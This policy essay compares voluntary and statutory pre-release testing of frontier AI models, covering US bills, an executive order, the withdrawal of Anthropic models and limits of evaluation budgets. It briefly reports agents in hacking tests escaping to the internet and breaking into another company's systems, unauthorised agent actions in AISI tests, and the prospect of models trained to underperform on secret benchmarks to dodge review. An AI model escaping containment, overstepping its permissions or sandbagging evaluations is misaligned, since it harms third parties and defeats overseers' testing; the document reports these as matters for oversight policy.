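Individual tests can become outdated even faster. Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower simulation in April 2026, and a newer version completed it the following month. A rule based on the April result would have been obsolete before legislators could vote on it. A voluntary scheme can change as soon as the parties agree, and the signatories of the White House accord have promised to revise their standards as models improve.

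However, a law could require developers to submit their most capable models and let the institute choose the tests, as AISI already does. Legislators would still have to define which models the duty covered, and that definition could become outdated, but they could let a regulator update it.

Voluntary arrangements can also be slow. The accord went more than two months without deadlines, and the White House kept its finished testing framework unpublished into September. Companies that write their own standards may also choose ones that every signatory can easily meet.

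### Whether its defenders think testing is sufficient

There is good evidence that voluntary testing is useful, since AISI's findings have led OpenAI to change its safeguards. Saying that it is enough, whether compared with a legal duty or in absolute terms, is a much stronger claim.

Trump comes closest to claiming that the accord is enough. He called it "a form of protection" and promised that the government would not limit AI's development. The companies that signed it were more careful, describing their controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", which implies that these measures are needed but not that they are enough. On the day of the signing, Amodei said that the technology has "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

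Outside supporters also tend to make the weaker claim. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

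British ministers mostly defend voluntary testing as better than the alternative. Reynolds's warning about foreign technology could be correct even if voluntary testing left a serious danger in place. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that testing was not enough, that the risks had grown, and that countries had to build up their own defences (Stan, 2026). On this view, testing gives governments warning of what is coming, but they must still prepare for a dangerous model that reaches the public anyway.

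The case that voluntary testing is enough therefore depends most on the claims about accidents and buyers. Expert testers, frank conversations and flexible rules can improve testing only if a developer submits its model. A developer would do so only if it served its own interests, and there is little evidence that customers and investors would punish it for refusing.

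## The case for making testing a legal duty

Supporters of a law argue that a developer can refuse a voluntary test and may lose little by refusing. They want to make outside testing compulsory for the most powerful models, and most also want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release.

Members of both American parties hold this view. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, when she and two colleagues outlined a bill in November 2026. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said developers ought to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer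 Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, had asked the Senate's leaders for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI also want Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

Some developers now support a limited duty. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint is milder. It would require developers to let the US centre test a model before release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated copy, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The centre could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

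Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If he is right, a badly drafted statute could protect the public less than no statute.

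### Why supporters do not want to rely on consent

Most people a dangerous model could harm are not its developer's customers. They can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a contract, and they have no say in whether it accepts a test. A legal duty would let their elected representatives make that decision for them. Lawmakers could instead make developers pay for the damage, but that would compensate people only after they had been harmed.

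A developer can also decline or withdraw. The campaign groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The companies with the most reason to refuse are those rushing a release or expecting an embarrassing result, and their models are the ones the public most needs tested. Even Anthropic, a regular participant, reportedly refused to give AISI one of its models, though this doesn't show that the model was more dangerous than the ones it submitted.

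Competition discourages voluntary restraint. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models and a thorough test takes a month. If only one company waits, its rival gets a month to win customers, but a law that makes both wait removes that advantage. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, makes this point about independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He welcomes the largest companies' support for regulation but wants a law to make monitors "a requirement of all companies".

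Some people in the industry seem to see the same problem. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The signatories did not ask for compulsory testing, but they would have had less reason to turn to the government if they had expected their employers to slow down individually.

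### Whether a duty would reach every competitor

The argument from competition works only if the duty covers the companies that compete with each other. Critics worry that developers would move abroad. A country can reduce that risk by applying the duty to every company that does business there, wherever it trains its models. A developer could then escape such an American law only by giving up its American customers as well as moving its laboratory. The threat of leaving is more believable in Britain, which is a smaller market and depends on foreign developers.

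Models with downloadable weights are harder to regulate. An American testing law could not have stopped the Chinese company Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2. A government also cannot recall a downloadable model after release, because it cannot find all the copies. This makes testing before release more valuable for downloadable models from domestic developers, but a domestic law cannot stop the release of untested foreign ones. That matters less if the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones, because governments can then learn from tests of the closed models which abilities will soon be available to everyone.

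Testing rules may also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. American legislators have tried to avoid this with financial thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, ties its duties to spending on AI. Its sponsors argued that this would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

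The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers in the July version. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company must retain an independent body to assess its safety continuously only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier.

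These thresholds protect small firms but leave out some dangerous models. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would never reach the top tier, because it would have no revenue. Developers may also learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The July bill would let officials raise the thresholds, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them.

### Who would do the testing, and how fast

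Government testers who depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model have a reason to be careful about criticising the developer. A statutory right of access would remove that reason. A power to block releases would also give the developer a reason to fix the problems the testers find.

Such a power could also cause long delays, because few people can run these tests. If the testers run out of time, OpenAI's blueprint lets the model go on sale, so the public bears the risk of an unfinished test. A licensing law would hold the model back until testing was finished, so the delay would hurt the developer and its customers instead. Developers would then have a strong interest in persuading Congress to fund the testers properly, but also an interest in persuading it to weaken the tests.

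Several American proposals deal with the shortage by using private evaluators, which the bills call independent verification organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accepts voluntary checks for everyday risks, such as unreliable business agents, but calls catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional". It favours licensing private verifiers over just giving the US centre more money, because many of the tests needed do not exist yet. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that verifiers can change their methods as models improve, whereas technical standards written into a statute stay fixed.

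But the companies may pay these verifiers. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result of an evaluation, which would rule out a bonus for a favourable report. It would be harder to stop an evaluator from judging a client leniently in the hope of further work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the government's auditor to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. The government would also need staff to license and supervise the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticises the bill for doing little to provide for the office that would do this work.

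A legal duty to test cannot make the tests more accurate. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and two colleagues wrote in 2025 that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks". Ho urged lawmakers to combine tests with a system for reporting harm after release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Most current proposals include such reporting, which a voluntary scheme can request but not enforce.

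### Three bills before Congress

In 2025, before the incidents of 2026, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme's stated purpose in their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), was to give Congress test evidence on which to base later regulation.

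The FRONTIER Act began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had persuaded her to support it. The bill they introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would have overridden state laws but also created a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

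By early December there were three current proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to congressional releases carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would do the testing and when the government could step in.

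| Proposal | Who must take part | Who tests | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the July version, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Licensed private verifiers | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
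| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act gives developers the most discretion and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, a verifier judges whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it does not have to approve each model. The verifier can see the company's unredacted records at any time. If it finds an imminent danger of catastrophe, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

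The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A longer suspension would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million a day. The time limits, required findings and hearing would protect companies from arbitrary bans, but they would also require the government to prove a danger before it could act.

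The MONITOR Act would reverse this by requiring developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it is the closest to how governments license medicines.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making the institutes' present work compulsory, since government staff would run the tests themselves. They would test models before a company used them internally and again before it sold them. The events of July 2026 support testing before internal use. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking evaluation had exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test required only before public release could have come too late to prevent the break-in.

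The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would let the US centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and in effect ban AI research that runs without human oversight. No voluntary agreement gives either institute anything like these powers.

The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost as soon as it passed, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, AI's hacking abilities would double almost four times in those 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules. Supporters of a law therefore need the voluntary agreements in the meantime, because no other arrangement is available.

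None of the three is close to becoming law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and was still waiting in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state laws. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place. Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

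### Britain's debate

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He defended the voluntary system by pointing out that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. This defence weakened in September, when the press reported that Anthropic had withheld a model.

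Later in July, supporters of a law gained another argument from unauthorised actions by AI agents during AISI's own hacking tests. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. eWEEK suggested that more such incidents could strengthen the case for a legal requirement. It also raised the question of whether the requirement should cover only the model, or also the tools, passwords and network access that turn a model into an agent. A model that passes a test of its answers could still do damage once a customer connects it to a company's systems.

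In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles first, Business Quarter reported in December. On 30 November, he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks on AI.

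An international agreement could answer the business secretary's objection to Britain acting alone, since the G20 includes both the United States and China. But unless members turned the compact's principles into national law, AISI would still need each developer's permission to test a model, and Britain would have delayed its own bill during the talks.

### What existing law already requires

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

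The Act lets developers do the evaluations themselves. Developers that sign a code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

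The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, for example when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission therefore has the powers that AISI lacks, but no general duty to test each model before release.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it, but they can comply by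 reporting that none did.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Both states define a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both also treat a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a reportable incident, but an earlier federal draft did not.

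How much SB 53 and the RAISE Act achieve will depend partly on the officials who apply them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53 a year after it passed, argues that California's choices will affect how other governments regulate AI. The frameworks that developers publish could help the institutes decide what to test, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine. But neither law requires a developer to give an unreleased model to a government tester.

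## The case that the voluntary scheme is an unwritten licence

Defenders of voluntary testing and supporters of a law usually agree that American developers are free to refuse a test. Other critics think this stopped being true in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models and then persuaded OpenAI to delay its own. In their view, the United States already licenses frontier models, but without a statute or published criteria. They consider this worse than a clear law, which would at least tell companies what to do, and worse than letting companies decide for themselves.

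These critics include the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. They base their case on an executive order, what officials did in the weeks after Trump signed it, and a framework the public has never seen.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for reviewing models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

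The process starts with a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides whether a model passes the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its next model will qualify.

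The order also calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners. The partners may get the model well before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could agree to keep it among those partners indefinitely.

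Before Trump shelved an earlier draft in May, the government had planned to ask for 90 days. According to press reports cited by Just Security, the cut to 30 days was critical to winning over sceptical companies.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had wanted to avoid a licensing regime because he thought the biggest developers would capture it.

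This clause gives developers limited protection. It applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves the departments' existing legal powers. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The government could therefore restrict a model under another law without violating the order, and it did so ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

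Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards before the launch. teiss reported that a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

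Another company then claimed it could get around the safeguards. An administration official told reporters that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On 12 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

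Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. By its account, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without any trick, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration's methods, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate.

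In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days off the market. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security problems. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. He did not set out a standard that other developers could follow.

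### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities and were not becoming stricter in general.

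OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. The Information reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company had agreed to it because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

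The US centre tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. When Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

Two weeks after the government showed what it could do to a developer that refused, OpenAI accepted a limit it openly disliked. Fear of similar treatment cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

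### A framework the public cannot read

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, sent a draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but it did not publish the framework. Many observers had expected to read it because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official replied that the fact that things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

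People who attended or heard about White House meetings the next day described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to the final version as possible. That would reduce the risk of testing a version that differs from the product but leave less time to fix any problems.

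Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

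The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested records on the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages, but it had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

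On 30 October the government refused to release a further 30 records totalling 60 pages, but provided an index describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, although an official had implied in August that it was unclassified. Another record is a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority for the framework.

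The other 28 records, which are emails to AI developers and one letter from the Commerce Department, identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and more than a month before the framework was complete, and the latest is dated 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing individual recipients before they had finished the rules for doing so, and they continued for at least two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

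The government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. The index appears to have remained the fullest official description of the framework in early December.

### What the critics want instead

The Center for American Progress worries mainly about abuse of power. In its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the president now controls the standards for new models, who gets them early and when they are released. With no published rules, the administration could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a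 rival's in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents these cases as hypothetical, but he notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply-chain risk.

Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a release, but he wants Congress to put it into law as a temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic takes a similar position. On the day it withdrew its models, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

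Free-market critics are more concerned about unpredictability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of OpenAI's limited release, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The post's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows how to qualify for approval. A company that wants to release a model as capable as Mythos can't find out which safeguards would satisfy officials, so it can't plan its work or spending around them.

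Dean Ball, who has worked in the White House's science and technology office, would regulate companies rather than individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed statutes that cover large AI developers. Officials would have less reason to approve models one by one if a company's legal duties did not depend on a particular model. According to the blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball also expects the courts to settle the dispute over the June restrictions and suggests that free-speech law may limit what the government can do to a language model.

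Other libertarians objected less. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed that it was voluntary, but he worried that it was vague about the NSA's choice of models, PBS reported. He spoke just after Trump signed the order, before the government had restricted any model.

A statute would not satisfy all the critics. Just Security's article argues that leading developers benefit from close cooperation with the White House, and that making the same process compulsory would only entrench those developers further. On this view, a good law would need to change who writes the rules as well as codify them.

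### Whether it amounts to a licence

The June letter required a government licence for foreign access to Anthropic's two models, and in practice for all access. OpenAI received no such letter, and no known document made government consent a legal condition of releasing GPT-5.6.

The penalties in Lutnick's letter were for breaking export controls, and the government has not punished anyone for refusing a test. Anthropic had taken part in testing, but the government still imposed a ban after the company declined to pause a release. A developer that refuses an informal request could lose its newest product overnight. Anthropic was especially exposed because it had recently filed confidentially to go public, and investors valued it at more than $900 billion.

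Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, came close to confirming the critics' reading when he testified to a House committee in July. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). The scheme is hard to call voluntary if developers who don't take part may face export controls.

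The legal basis for using those tools is weak. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was required, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for ordinary export licences.

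Lutnick cited two powers. One covers exports for military-intelligence use by a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce had never used it, according to an expert cited by teiss.

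Both powers apply only if using a model counts as exporting it, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It has also said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

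The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own on the model's answers. This danger is real, and Anthropic itself has often warned about it. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though an engineer can, with much effort, work out the source code from them. The legal technology company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

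The threat can work even if its legal basis is weak. Anthropic believed the letter was based on a misunderstanding but still complied within hours, because challenging it could have taken months. A statute could provide protections that Anthropic lacked, such as the time limits and hearings in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

The administration replies that no company needs permission, that testing and meetings are voluntary, and that officials make their own assessment of the risks. Kessler denied that the action against Anthropic had been "based on a phone call". Much of this could be true. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service interprets the order itself as stopping short of licensing, and warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part. The framework also leaves out open models and probably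 many less advanced closed ones.

"Licence" is therefore too strong a word for American AI as a whole, but it fairly describes what developers of the most capable closed models faced in the summer of 2026. This makes the American record harder to use as evidence about commercial incentives. A developer that submitted a model after June may have wanted the testers' help or its customers' trust, or may have feared another letter from the commerce secretary.

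The critics compare unwritten discretion with a well-written statute and with free choice, and the first comparison is more convincing. Unwritten discretion looks worse than such a statute in almost every respect except speed, since officials acted within days and Congress has yet to pass a law. Whether it is worse than free choice depends on how dangerous the models were. If Fable 5 could have helped criminals attack hospitals or banks, the ban, though hasty and secretive, may have protected people whom a purely voluntary scheme would have left exposed. But if Anthropic was right about the weakness, its customers lost 19 days of access for almost no benefit.

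### Who gains from secret rules

Secrecy gives an advantage to companies that have seen the framework. A developer that knows the rules can build secure storage early, plan its launch around a 30-day review and ask officials about a model while it is still in training. A competitor that knows only what the press has reported might finish a model before learning that it has to wait. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The three companies that edited the draft could also suggest requirements that they already met.

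The benefits may extend to the big developers' customers. A trusted partner can use the strongest models before its competitors and find flaws in its own software before attackers have the same tool. According to the government's index, officials drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. A business that already buys from a leading developer may therefore have a better chance of early access than one that buys from a smaller company. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to be well placed for selection.

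Small developers are better off in some ways. A company whose models are well below the threshold avoids the delay and the expensive security, and the framework places no restrictions on open models after release. The disadvantage would grow as a smaller company caught up with the leaders, because it would then need to know where the threshold was.

If the government published the benchmark's questions, developers could train models to do badly on them and avoid review. But it could keep the questions secret and still publish the deadlines, the security requirements and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. It lists more basic matters that remain unclear: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with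 foreign governments, which could include Britain's.

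## What a test before release can and cannot show

Models would go through the same kinds of test under a legal duty as under a voluntary agreement, so the limits of testing apply to both. One limit is that testers learn much more from a model's success than from its failure. If a model takes over a simulated company network, the testers know it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have done a poor job of eliciting it, by giving the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Somebody who tries harder later may get a different result.

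AISI acknowledged in an appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it may underestimate models' abilities, particularly in the hands of an attacker. Its testers often could not fine-tune the models, gave the models less computing power than they could have used, and did not always build software suited to the task.

### How the computing budget changes the result

Testers usually stop an AI agent once it has used a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) raised that limit in stages and recorded how the scores changed. It measured hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the first figure would think the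 models could replace about two hours of a hacker's work, when they could replace nearly two working days.

Models showed some abilities only when they were allowed to use many tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's hacking suite needed at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AI agents use more tokens on longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit in a test therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these probably include the most damaging attacks. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones, so a test that keeps the same limit becomes less informative with each generation.

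The token budget used in a test also affects estimates of progress. Among models from the past year, AISI's trend line for hacking ability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In February, AISI used the smaller budget to estimate that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. If the same difference applied to that estimate, the doubling time would be about three months.

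*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. An attacker needs money to get these gains, but no particular technical knowledge. As tokens become cheaper, more people will be able to afford such budgets.

More computing power did not improve scores on a set of health questions, where every model reached its best score within the usual budget. It seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Once extra tokens stop improving a model's score, a failure is better evidence that the model cannot do the task. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that would show that scores have stopped improving, but it warns that the most informative tests may be expensive.

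### What a clean run of trials proves

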